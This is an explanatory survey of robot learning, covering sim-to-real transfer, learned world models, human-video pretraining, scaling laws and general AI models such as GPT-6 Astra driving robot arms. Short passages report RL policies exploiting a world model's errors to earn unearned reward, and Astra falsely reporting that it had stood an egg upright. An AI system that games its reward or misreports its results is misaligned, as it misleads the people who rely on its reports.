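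Squint's 91% and this 6.3% both come from policies that went straight from simulation to a real arm. The robots and training methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but the quality of the simulated copy probably explains much of the gap. A general robot would need either accurate copies of many places or a steady supply of real data. Shi and colleagues note that direct transfer can also succeed with enough variety and scale. Their simulator handled only rigid objects, which excludes shirts, cables and food.

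### Practising inside a learned world model

A *world model* learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action, so nobody has to write equations for how cloth folds. Many of these models take the current camera images and a planned movement, and generate video of what the cameras would show next.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, used such a model as a place to practise. Training starts from an image recorded on the real robot. The policy proposes a chunk of movements, the video model generates the resulting views, and a value network estimates how close each view is to a finished task. The advantage of the chunk is

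A = average of V(ô₁), …, V(ô_H) − V(o)

where o is the starting image and ô₁ to ô_H are the predicted ones. If the starting image has a value of 0.40 and the predicted images average 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. The policy then trains on the chunk with this advantage as an extra input, much as in RECAP. The robot doesn't have to move, and training doesn't have to imagine the whole task to find out whether a chunk helped.

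| Task | Imitation | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort bricks from a moving conveyor | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Pack clothes into a backpack and zip it | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Close a box around a cup | 35% | 60% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues ran their own version of RECAP on π0.5, using the same real data as RISE. The backpack result is especially interesting because soft materials are hard to simulate conventionally.

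RISE still needs real-world data, which for each task included demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and human corrections. In one test on the brick task, success fell from 50% to 5% when the share of recorded real data in the training mix was cut from 60% to 10%. The method also replaces robot time with computing. Training the video model took about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and adapting it to the tasks took three more days on eight.

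### When a policy exploits the model's mistakes

A learned model can produce convincing video of something impossible. For example, it might sometimes show a block rising with the gripper even though the fingers missed it. RL then rewards the policy for the miss, so the policy learns to repeat it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be useful for comparing policies but still unsafe for training them.

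Small errors can also add up. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, approximate the resulting error in the critic's score as

ΔQ ≈ E[ ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + … ]

where ε_k is the model's error at step k and γ discounts later steps. If the model makes every step look better by just 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the total error approaches 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. That equals the whole reward for completing a task, so a useless movement could score as highly as a success.

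RISE limits this problem by generating at most two chunks in a row before returning to a real image. WorldSample keeps the robot practising in the real world and uses a video model to get more training data from each attempt. It takes a recorded stretch of movement, changes the commands slightly and generates video of what might have happened. A separate network labels the result a success or failure. To keep the critic from overestimating, training balances generated successes against generated failures. It also uses less generated data while the policy's actions are still uncertain. New attempts by the real robot keep improving the video model.

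Across five tasks, WorldSample averaged 82% success after 64 minutes of training, compared with 56% after 83 minutes for a version of HIL-SERL that used only real experience. On an insertion task, WorldSample reached 95%, compared with 63% for HIL-SERL. On assembly, the hardest task, it reached only 42%, compared with 10%. The robot's own attempts, including failures, improved the video model much more than demonstrations did, probably because a model trained only on successful grasps can't reliably predict missed ones.

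### Rebuild the real world, or practise in it?

Kyle Vedder argued in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026) that conventional simulators, whose physics is written by hand, will bring RL into robotics. His plan, "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", is to rebuild real scenes in a simulator, train a policy there, and transfer it to the robot.

Vedder starts with language models, which first learned by imitating text from the web, then by imitating more carefully chosen examples, and were still often confidently wrong. He says developers largely fixed this by letting the models work through problems and rewarding correct results, and that most training computation now goes into this kind of practice. He thinks robotics is still in the imitation stage. In his view, people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task until it becomes reliable, so it will need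 to practise at scale after pretraining.

The comparison with language models supports RL after imitation more than it supports simulators in particular. The rules of arithmetic are the same in training as in use, but a simulated shirt only approximates a real one. Vedder's plan also requires rebuilding a great many scenes in simulation, which companies are trying to make cheaper. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes technology for turning one physical task into many adjustable simulations, developed by SceniX, a start-up that joined World Labs in July. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses research in which AI coding agents build the simulations and write the rewards without any demonstrations. He points out that the robot then learns to satisfy the assumptions in that code, so engineers still have to test the result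 on hardware.

Hausman and Tobi Springenberg prefer to train robots in the real world. They told Sequoia Capital that Physical Intelligence uses simulation as a research tool but did all the RL for π∗0.6 on physical robots. Springenberg gave the example of a robot folding chocolate boxes. A new shipment of flat cardboard had poorly cut perforations, so the sheets stuck together and the robot sometimes put two on the table at once. It learned to separate them and move the extra one back. A simulator that always supplied one sheet at a time would never have produced this problem.

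Hausman also said he had not seen RL in simulation bring the same progress to handling objects as it had to walking. Squint, RL-Co and RISE, which came after the interview, weaken that objection for small tasks. They don't answer Springenberg's objection, because people or recordings still determine what each one's practice environment contains. Humanoid's tote-lifting work, which matched curves between simulation and reality, has the same limitation.

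The two approaches could work together. Once a real robot has encountered cardboard sheets that stick together, an engineer can add them to the simulator. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the fault. When Physical Intelligence's robot pressed coffee grounds too hard, people fixed the problem with 30 to 50 corrected episodes, which is probably less work than modelling ground coffee. For rare faults the simulator has a clear advantage, because it can start every practice attempt with two sheets stuck together, while the robot in the factory has to wait for the next bad shipment.

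## Does a robot's breadth come from reinforcement learning or from imitation?

So far, robots' breadth has come mostly from imitation. The robots that cope with the widest range of places and objects first learned from huge collections of human movement, recorded from people controlling robots, using hand-held grippers or doing chores with cameras on their heads. RL has mainly made robots faster and more reliable at jobs they could already do. It has also begun to supply data for imitation, as π0.7 learned partly from episodes recorded by robots that had practised with RL.

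### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had a humanoid robot tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in them. The robot ran Helix 2.5, a model that Figure had pretrained on recordings of people. For comparison, Figure also tested a network with the same design and the same task training but no pretraining. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, lists the results:

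| Task | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13–15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the total without pretraining, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. An attempt failed if even one toy was left on the floor or if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. The testing was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from the homes.

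Figure calls these results "zero-shot", meaning that the homes and objects were new. The company collected no data in the 30 homes, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the task training data. Figure had already fine-tuned the model on tidying, folding and bed-making in other places, with a separate version for each task. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can do a learned chore in an unfamiliar home, but not whether it can do a chore it was never taught.

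An attempt counts only if every part succeeds, so the jump from 5% to 40% on the toys overstates the improvement on each toy. If a typical attempt has 14 toys and each one is an independent chance to fail, a 5% success rate means the robot puts away about 81% of toys correctly, and a 40% rate means about 94%. Pretraining therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the failures on each toy. To clear the whole room nine times in ten, the robot would need to succeed with more than 99% of toys, which means reducing its remaining failures by about a factor of eight.

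Only the pretraining differed, so it must account for the gap between 8% and 56%. RL may have contributed to both systems. Figure had trained the balance controller of its previous model, Helix 02, by RL in simulation. If Helix 2.5 uses a similar controller, the comparison network without pretraining presumably had it too.

The comparison is less informative about how good human recordings are relative to other kinds of pretraining, because the weaker network started from random weights. Helix 02 had started from a vision-language model, as most VLAs do, and a comparison network with that advantage might have scored well above 8%. A second comparison, reported by the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, partly addresses this. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as a Helix 02 policy and matched its success rate, even though the Helix 02 data came from the place where Figure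 tested that policy.

### The Index dataset

The recordings come from Index, a dataset that Figure collects through a phone app. Figure pays people to film themselves doing ordinary work, such as cooking, changing a car's oil or clearing restaurant tables. In *Introducing Index*, Figure reported 264,000 downloads in 108 countries, $15 million in payments and 30 minutes of new video every second. Software discards poor recordings and near-duplicates, people check for fraud, and Figure then rebalances what is left so that common tasks don't dominate. Every 1,000 hours contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places.

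None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, so it is unlikely that Figure simply trained the model for its own test. But a small share of such a large dataset can still be a lot of examples. People upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, and 1.9% of a single day's uploads would be about 820 hours before filtering, which is enough practice to make a person very experienced at folding towels.

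### How a robot can imitate someone who isn't a robot

A video of a person contains no motor commands, so researchers have to work out the movement from the images. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, covering more than 6,000 tasks. For each frame, software estimates the camera's motion and the positions of 21 points on the hand. It records the arm's action as the wrist's movement relative to its position at the start of each chunk of actions, which cancels out the motion of the person's head. It then converts the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. A VLA learns to predict these movements by flow matching, as it would from robot data.

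The model still has to learn about the robot's own cameras and arms. Zheng and colleagues trained it on another 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot recordings, made in matching scenes with matching cameras. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The five tasks included peeling one card off a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Pretraining on human video raised average task completion by more than 55% over a model trained from scratch. On most tasks, the large, noisy collection of human video alone also helped more than the small matched set alone.

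Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added human video to VLAs that had already trained on varying amounts of robot data. The videos helped only once the robot data covered enough scenes, tasks and types of robot. They then nearly doubled performance in situations that only people had demonstrated. In one test, for example, the robot data showed how to put eggs in cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. Physical Intelligence found that with little pretraining, the model had separate internal representations of human hands and robot grippers, and that these overlapped more as the robot data became more varied.

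Helix 2.5 seems to contradict this, since Figure pretrained it on human recordings alone. The results may differ because of the amount of human data or the order of training. In both cases, breadth was linked to the variety of recorded behaviour and did not require RL.

### How π0.7 learns from good and bad examples

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) described generalization, not agility or dexterity, as the biggest challenge in robotics, because every home has different objects in different places. The company tested the model on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. A year later, π0.7 extended the range of tasks, largely by using recordings that engineers would normally throw away.

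To stop the model from copying the mistakes in these recordings, Ai and colleagues attach a description to each training episode that gives its length to the nearest 500 steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and, for each part of the recording, whether the robot is making a mistake. At test time, they always request a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed matching the fastest 15% of episodes for that task. The descriptions serve a similar purpose to RECAP's labels, but people score the quality and mark the mistakes.

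To test whether the descriptions matter, Ai and colleagues ranked their demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality. They trained one model with descriptions and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and all of them. As worse data was added, the models with descriptions kept improving, while those without could get worse. A company that adds descriptions can therefore keep failures and its old robots' attempts in the training data, and these are much cheaper to produce than perfect demonstrations.

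The second aid is a *subgoal image*. A separate network takes the current camera views and the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and draws what each camera should show when the step is done. It draws new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds. π0.7 then has the easier task of finding movements that lead from the current view to the drawn one. Ai and colleagues started this network from an image generator trained on web data, so it can draw scenes that no robot has recorded. The training data showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never back. In a test of the reverse task, π0.7 succeeded only with the subgoal images.

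### How π0.7 matched the RL specialists

π0.7's training data includes recordings of the π∗0.6 robots practising espresso, laundry and box tasks with RL. Without fine-tuning for these tasks, the single π0.7 model did about as well as the separate π∗0.6 model for each one, and it completed more boxes and more mixed laundry per hour.

Ai and colleagues call this *distillation*. RL finds a good way of doing the job, and the general model learns it through ordinary imitation of the robot's recorded attempts. When they left out all the episodes that robots had recorded on their own, performance fell on all of these jobs, and speed fell the most. This is good evidence that robots' own attempts add something to human demonstrations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because some of the excluded episodes came from policies that had never been trained with it.

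### New rooms, new arms and new appliances

The tests of breadth varied one thing at a time. To test new places, Ai and colleagues used four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The 14 scenarios had three to six instructions each, such as tidying items or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6 did.

The shirt-folding test moved π0.7 from smaller robots to large industrial arms. It matched the human operators' success rate and completed 85.6% of the steps on average, compared with 90.9% for the operators. It also changed its technique on two tasks, which a model that replayed recorded movements could not have done. When folding shirts, operators of the smaller robots usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits arms mounted at the sides. When putting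 a shirt in a bag, the small robot had needed one arm to hold the bag open, but the larger robot did the whole job with one arm.

π0.7 could do some short new tasks from an instruction alone, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or wiping headphones with a cloth. For longer new tasks it needed step-by-step coaching, which enabled it to put the sweet potato in the air fryer, empty the air fryer and toast a bagel.

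### Did π0.7 already know how to use an air fryer?

Ai and colleagues had no robot episodes of these three tasks, but similar appliances appeared in other contexts in their videos of people and in datasets from other laboratories. A sceptic can therefore argue that π0.7 was copying something close to its training data and would fail with an appliance missing from that data.

The company largely accepts the premise and grants that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations, but replies that generalization consists of remixing. The user can ask for a behaviour instead of collecting data for it, whether the behaviour is new or recombines familiar parts.

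This is a fair answer for someone using the robot, but it is less useful for predicting what robots will be able to do. If π0.7 can combine skills freely, the number of tasks it can do should grow much faster than the dataset. If it needs a close example for each task, its range will grow only as fast as people record new examples, and it will keep failing with unusual objects.

When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model became much worse at short new tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less damage, so variety clearly mattered more than volume. But the result fits both explanations, because the most varied data is also the most likely to contain a close match to a new task. A more decisive experiment would be to delete every recording of an air fryer or anything like one, retrain the model, and repeat the test. A simpler check would be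 to rank the test tasks by their similarity to the nearest training episode and see how quickly success falls as similarity decreases.

The person coaching π0.7 did the planning, deciding that the drawer had to open before the potato went in, so the test measured only the model's ability to carry out unfamiliar steps.

### Scaling laws for robot data

If breadth comes from recorded behaviour, the next question is how much more of it robots need. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model improves with more data, more computing power or a larger network. For its model GEN-0, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives

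L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the error in predicting the next recorded action after fine-tuning, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope −α.

The amount of data needed to reduce the error depends heavily on the exponent α, because doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α is 0.1, each doubling cuts the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. If α is 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as much. In November 2025, Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. At that rate, reaching ten times as much data would take nearly five years, and reaching 1,024 times as much would take more than 500. Collection is speeding up, but even when the curve looks smooth on a logarithmic graph,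 further improvement can take a very large amount of data.

On the EgoScale curve, which has a slightly different shape, the error falls by a fixed *amount* each time the hours of video double. The fit is almost perfect (R² = 0.9983, where 1 means that every point lies on the line). Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours reduced the error as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, though the second step took ten times as many additional hours. Repeating the whole gain from 1,000 to 20,000 hours would take another twentyfold increase, to 400,000 hours. The line can't continue forever, because the error would eventually become negative.

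| Model | Pretraining data | What improved with more data |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours of real-world handling | Prediction error on 16 sets of tasks; success on real robots |
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours of human video | Prediction error; task completion on a real robot |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers | Prediction error; success in new places with new objects |
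| Helix 2.5 | Parts of Index, over an eightfold range | Prediction error |

The hand-held grippers in the third row resemble the end of a robot arm and let a person record a chore without a robot. *RDT2* used more than 10,000 hours of such recordings to train a model meant to control new kinds of robot without retraining. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) combined its 100,000 hours of recordings with a smaller stock of robot data, including 7,200 hours collected in real homes. Success in unfamiliar places rose steadily with more pretraining data and larger networks, with no sign of levelling off.

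Pretraining also reduced the data needed for new tasks. With an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of tests on jobs such as packing a phone and loading laundry. π0.5 succeeded in 40%, and in 53% with up to about 40 hours per task. The advantage is large, but π0.5 was 15 months old by then.

More hours of similar data help much less than more varied data. According to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*, Fanqi Lin and colleagues found roughly power-law gains from adding environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in a fixed setting eventually contributed little. Generalist AI likewise found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. It also found that the network has to be large enough, since networks with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven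 billion continued to learn.

### Does a lower prediction error mean a better robot?

Prediction error is popular because a computer can measure it in minutes on stored recordings, without a robot. But it leaves out the situations that a robot's own mistakes create.

A model's error against recorded actions can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose people grip a cup either 1 centimetre to the left of its centre or 1 centimetre to the right, equally often, and both grips work. A model that always predicts the centre is off by 1 centimetre every time, so its average squared error is 1. A model that picks left or right at random matches the recording half the time and misses by 2 centimetres the other half, so its average squared error is 2. If gripping the cup at its centre doesn't work, the first model always fails to pick it up, while the second always succeeds despite having twice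 the error.

Generalist AI therefore also measures *reverse KL divergence*, which is low when the movements a model generates are ones that people make. In its tests of eight pretraining datasets, the dataset with the highest prediction error on workplace tasks had the lowest reverse KL divergence.

Still, models with lower error have generally worked better on real robots. Generalist AI confirmed the trend in blind tests, and Zheng and colleagues found that error correlated strongly with performance. In their tests, average task completion rose steadily with more pretraining data, from 0.30 for the model pretrained on 1,000 hours. But that correlation rests on only five amounts of pretraining data, and any two measures that improve with data will appear closely related. It is little help in predicting success rates for other models or tasks.

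Figure used its smaller training runs to predict the error of its largest run to four decimal places, but it did not publish a matching curve for success in the homes, which is what a buyer would want to know. Xiaomi's evidence is more useful here because Xiaomi measured success directly at each scale.

### What RL adds, and how it gets back into the general model

Under a scaling law with α = 0.1, halving the prediction error in imitation learning takes 1,024 times the data. With RL, Humanoid's robot cut its failure rate at lifting totes from 22.4% to 1.1% in about four days of practice. Prediction error and failure rate are different measures, and the extra data would help with every task, while the practice was for one. Because of that difference in scope, it is more efficient to use recordings of people to teach a robot general knowledge, such as what a towel is, and RL to gain the last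 few points of reliability on a particular job.

RL also depends on imitation. RECAP mostly chooses among movements the robot already makes, so pretraining the model on varied behaviour gives it more to choose from. This may explain Generalist AI's remark that models with *high* prediction error and low reverse KL can be better starting points for RL, while those with low scores on both tend to be better for further imitation. The first kind still produces several ways of doing a task, and the robot can then learn through practice which works best.

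Distillation can transfer what a specialist learns back to the general model, so the next round of practice can start from a better policy. Ai and colleagues suggest also using RL on unfamiliar tasks, where π0.7 now succeeds 60–80% of the time. That is a much better starting point than the scripts Google's grasping robots started with in 2018, which succeeded 15–30% of the time.

There is still no evidence that RL episodes make a model broader. When Ai and colleagues tested the effect of removing the robots' own attempts, they did so only on espresso, laundry and boxes, which the specialists had practised. Their tests on new tasks removed varied data of all kinds. If a π0.7 trained without the RL episodes did just as well in the unfamiliar kitchens and with the air fryer, practice would be adding skill only at particular jobs; if it did worse, practice would also be helping with jobs that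 nobody has taught the robot.

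## Can general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra control robots directly?

General-purpose AI models can now control robots directly, but only slowly, and mainly on tasks that need little precision. In September 2026, researchers began to find that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model meant for computer work, coding and science, could choose a robot arm's movements from camera images without a specialised robot model. It does best when the hard part is working out what to do, and does badly at inserting, pouring and handling objects with fingers, where trained policies still perform better.

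### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The idea of using a general-purpose language model to direct a robot predates ChatGPT. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces it to Google's SayCan of April 2022. A language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, starting with finding a rag, and other software moved the robot. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) later combined planning and movement in one model. The newer approach leaves the general-purpose model unchanged and gives it access to the robot.

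*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study published two months before Astra's release, compared four ways for a model to control a robot: choosing every movement itself, writing a control program, sending commands to a pretrained policy, or training a new policy by RL. The study tested twelve models, mostly in simulation.

The models did badly at direct control. With a simulated arm, they succeeded in 0–5.5% of attempts at kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and none could get a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Writing programs worked better for a four-legged robot, and several models wrote code that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds. The models did best with pretrained policies. With one for walking, they could steer the four-legged robot through simple simulated spaces, but none could guide a real one around a loop of office corridors.

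Many failures came from misjudging where things were. On one real-world walk, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin to the left of a crosshair drawn on the camera image and concluded that the bin was out of the way. The robot walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In the kitchen tests, Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could place on the image to identify an object and get its distance. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

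### The speed problem

A legged robot in these tests needed about 83 commands a second, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one, enough time for the robot to need 200 to 400. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model computed its next command, both for legged robots and for simple problems such as balancing a pendulum. Their results for direct control in these paused tests are an upper limit on what the models could do in real time, because a real robot can't be paused. They didn't pause the simulator for the arm, which stays where it is between commands.

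Astra can be slower still, because it reasons at length before answering. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the robotics company Galbot (2026) had it guide a simulated humanoid over an obstacle course. A 30-second run required 250 answers averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours of waiting. The humanoid did not reach the goal in any of its five attempts.

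One remedy is to request several movements at a time, as VLAs do, but the robot then carries them out without the model seeing the results. The VLA π0.7 replaces its plan about once a second. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese report on Astra's effect on the robotics industry, gives 18.56 seconds as the time for a single answer. If a cup slips just after the movement starts, the robot may not react for most of that time. The same report mentions a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, which is time for about two answers. In another test, putting pens in a holder took four hours and cost $55.

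Models will get faster, and VLAs were also slow at first. According to Williams, the largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and produced only one to three commands a second. VLAs became faster partly because developers made the networks much smaller and had them predict many commands at once. Shrinking Astra in the same way might remove some of the general knowledge that makes it useful. If it stays large, it has to run in a data centre. The robot then also depends on its network connection, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*.

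### What Astra can do without a trained robot policy

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of Astra controlling robot arms by itself. Astra made 50 attempts at each of the 42 simulated two-arm tasks in RoboDojo, with up to 100 turns per attempt. At each turn, it received three camera images, the positions of the arms and a text record of the attempt so far, and replied with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software rejected impossible targets, worked out the joint movements and carried them out before the next turn.

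Astra's average success rate was 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed only 0.9% with the same software, so the software can't explain Astra's result. The average hides very large differences between tasks:

| Task | Astra | Best specialised model on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
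| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects according to an instruction | 30% | 0.7% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

In one attempt at the tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. It failed more than three-quarters of the time, even though it had a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialised models lacked.

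Tests on real robots show the same pattern. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra, using a robot arm, put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports 90% success at selecting objects with a two-armed robot, at about $5 an attempt, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on simulation partly because some of Astra's movements had damaged their equipment.

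These tests are zero-shot in that nobody trained Astra for the particular robot or task, but it may still have learned from robot data. Vedder says that OpenAI pretrained it on first-person video and teleoperation recordings, and he credits this for its ability to do basic tasks, citing tests by a group called Robocurve. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, focuses on other uses and doesn't confirm this training. Another possible explanation is a general improvement in spatial reasoning, since Astra is also very good at 3D modelling. If Vedder is right, Astra's skill too comes partly from imitation, and its success is weaker evidence of what a robot can do with general knowledge alone.

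The results have changed OpenAI's plans. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company had moved its robotics researchers into its main research team. OpenAI had started the year expecting to build on its video generator, Sora, but found that it could apply its general models to robots directly. It was also under pressure to cut costs. OpenAI says it isn't giving up on robotics this time, unlike in 2020. If this approach works, general-purpose robots could arrive soon without researchers settling whether robots need RL.

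### Giving the model ready-made skills

The other way around the speed problem is to let the general model make a few slow decisions and leave fast movement to another system. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen the robot had never been in. Astra could use five skills: walk to a place, pick something up, put it down, open a drawer, and take something out of a drawer.

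The robot first explored the kitchen, with Astra choosing where to look. Astra then used the recordings to build a 3D copy of the room in a simulator, which helped it keep track of things outside the camera's view. When the researchers asked the robot to gather the coffee bags and throw away the spoiled cartons, Astra chose a skill and a target for each step and used the outcome to decide what to do next. In a second task, the robot fetched medicine from a closed drawer and threw out a carton. The researchers didn't collect any training data in that kitchen.

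Huh and colleagues present the two tasks as videos, which show that the system can work but not how often it succeeds. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), noted that the footage was heavily sped up and that the robot did no rummaging, which tidying often requires. A clip of the robot reaching into a drawer plays at up to 14 times real speed.

HomeBody doesn't use a VLA, but it still needs software for walking and grasping. Companies often train a humanoid's balance by RL in simulation, as Figure did. Someone has to program or train each new skill in the library, so the robot's range of movements grows no faster than before. Astra lets the robot combine those movements in a new place without new training.

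Galbot tested a setup that combined Astra more closely with π0.5, which generated a sequence of 50 small movements. Astra then either carried out the first few or replaced them with its own correction.

| Simulated tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks with two arms | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with one arm, mostly moving named objects | 36% | 98% | 92% |
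| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands (score out of 100) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

Each percentage for Astra comes from 50 attempts, and the 16% for π0.5 is an estimate from published results. On the RoboDojo tasks, 86% of the combined system's movements came from π0.5. In the first and third rows, π0.5 had trained on the tasks being tested, so its movements were roughly right and Astra could correct it when it went wrong. It had not trained on the tasks in the second row, and its proposals there hindered more than they helped.

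Berman and colleagues had found that on a standard set of 40 tasks, a VLA called MolmoAct did better alone than with any of their models supervising it. Mythos Preview overrode it too often. However, on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, several of the models sometimes succeeded. Galbot's result may differ partly because Astra judges movements better, but Galbot also chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 usually failed, which left more to correct.

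### Rehearsing a movement, or writing a program for it

Most of these systems can detect a mistaken movement only after making it. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets a vision-language model preview the movement on screen first. The model marks a target in the camera views, and planning software draws a translucent robot in the pose it would reach and reports whether the real arm could get there. The model can rotate or shift this preview repeatedly before the arm moves. If the held object then ends up slightly off target, the model drags it to the right place in the image, and the software converts the drag into a movement.

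With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a fast Google model, this succeeded in 28.9% of attempts on a simulated benchmark designed to test unfamiliar positions and tasks, compared with 12.8% for π0.5. Adding a library of written skills raised the success rate to 75.6%. These skills are instructions with reference pictures, such as what to check before letting go of a bowl. AI models wrote them using one expert demonstration per training task and corrections from people. The robot still learned from human examples, but the model read advice drawn from them instead of being retrained. An attempt cost only 20 cents, but it took about 31 model calls and 150 seconds, which is slow for picking up a bowl.

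A model can also write a program, which the robot can then run at full speed without waiting for further answers. ASPIRE, the best code-writing system on the same benchmark, succeeded 72% of the time, while a simpler system scored 18–23%. ASPIRE diagnoses failed attempts, repairs its programs and keeps the useful parts. Code-writing agents also depend on the commands engineers give them. One study, CaP-X, found that they did worse as researchers took away ready-made commands and left them with more basic ones.

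The most recent comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), tested models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated G1. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine, although robots trained by imitation already load laundry in the real world.

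### Can a general model supervise reinforcement learning?

A general model might be more useful for supervising RL than for replacing it. It could take over some of the judging that people still do. Speed matters much less for judging than for controlling a robot, because a model can take 40 seconds to judge an attempt that has already finished.

Berman and colleagues let the models they tested run the whole training process in simulation, including choosing the reward, the network and the training schedule. On simple control problems, nearly all the models did worse by training a policy than by writing a controller in Python. The exception was a new pinball-like game, where only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a good policy. Given four hours to train legged robots, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the best policies, and newer Claude models did better than older ones. These tests came before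 Astra and involved no real-world training.

General-purpose models can also misjudge whether they have completed a task. In Galbot's tests, Astra once reported that it had stood an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side. World Action Agent partly addresses this problem by having a second model check the first one's work. When the first model wrote a skill for turning on a stove, its first draft counted any movement of the knob as success. The second model rejected the draft, and the final version required a sign that the stove was on.

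The kind of mistake a judge makes matters as well as the number. RL can work despite some errors, as it did with Google's grasping robots. But if the judge regularly accepts eggs lying on their sides, the robot will learn to leave them that way.

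## How reliable are learned robots outside the laboratory?

Learned robots now do some paid work, such as folding laundry and packing orders, but people still take over when the robots get stuck. These robots have trained for their particular jobs, and similar models usually fail when testers give them unfamiliar tasks in ordinary places. Scores on shared tests are rising quickly, especially in simulation, but the published records are still well short of 99.9% reliability without human help.

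### What a 99.9% success rate requires

One bad step can ruin a chore. If a chore has 50 steps and a robot gets each one right with probability p, it completes the chore with probability p⁵⁰:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

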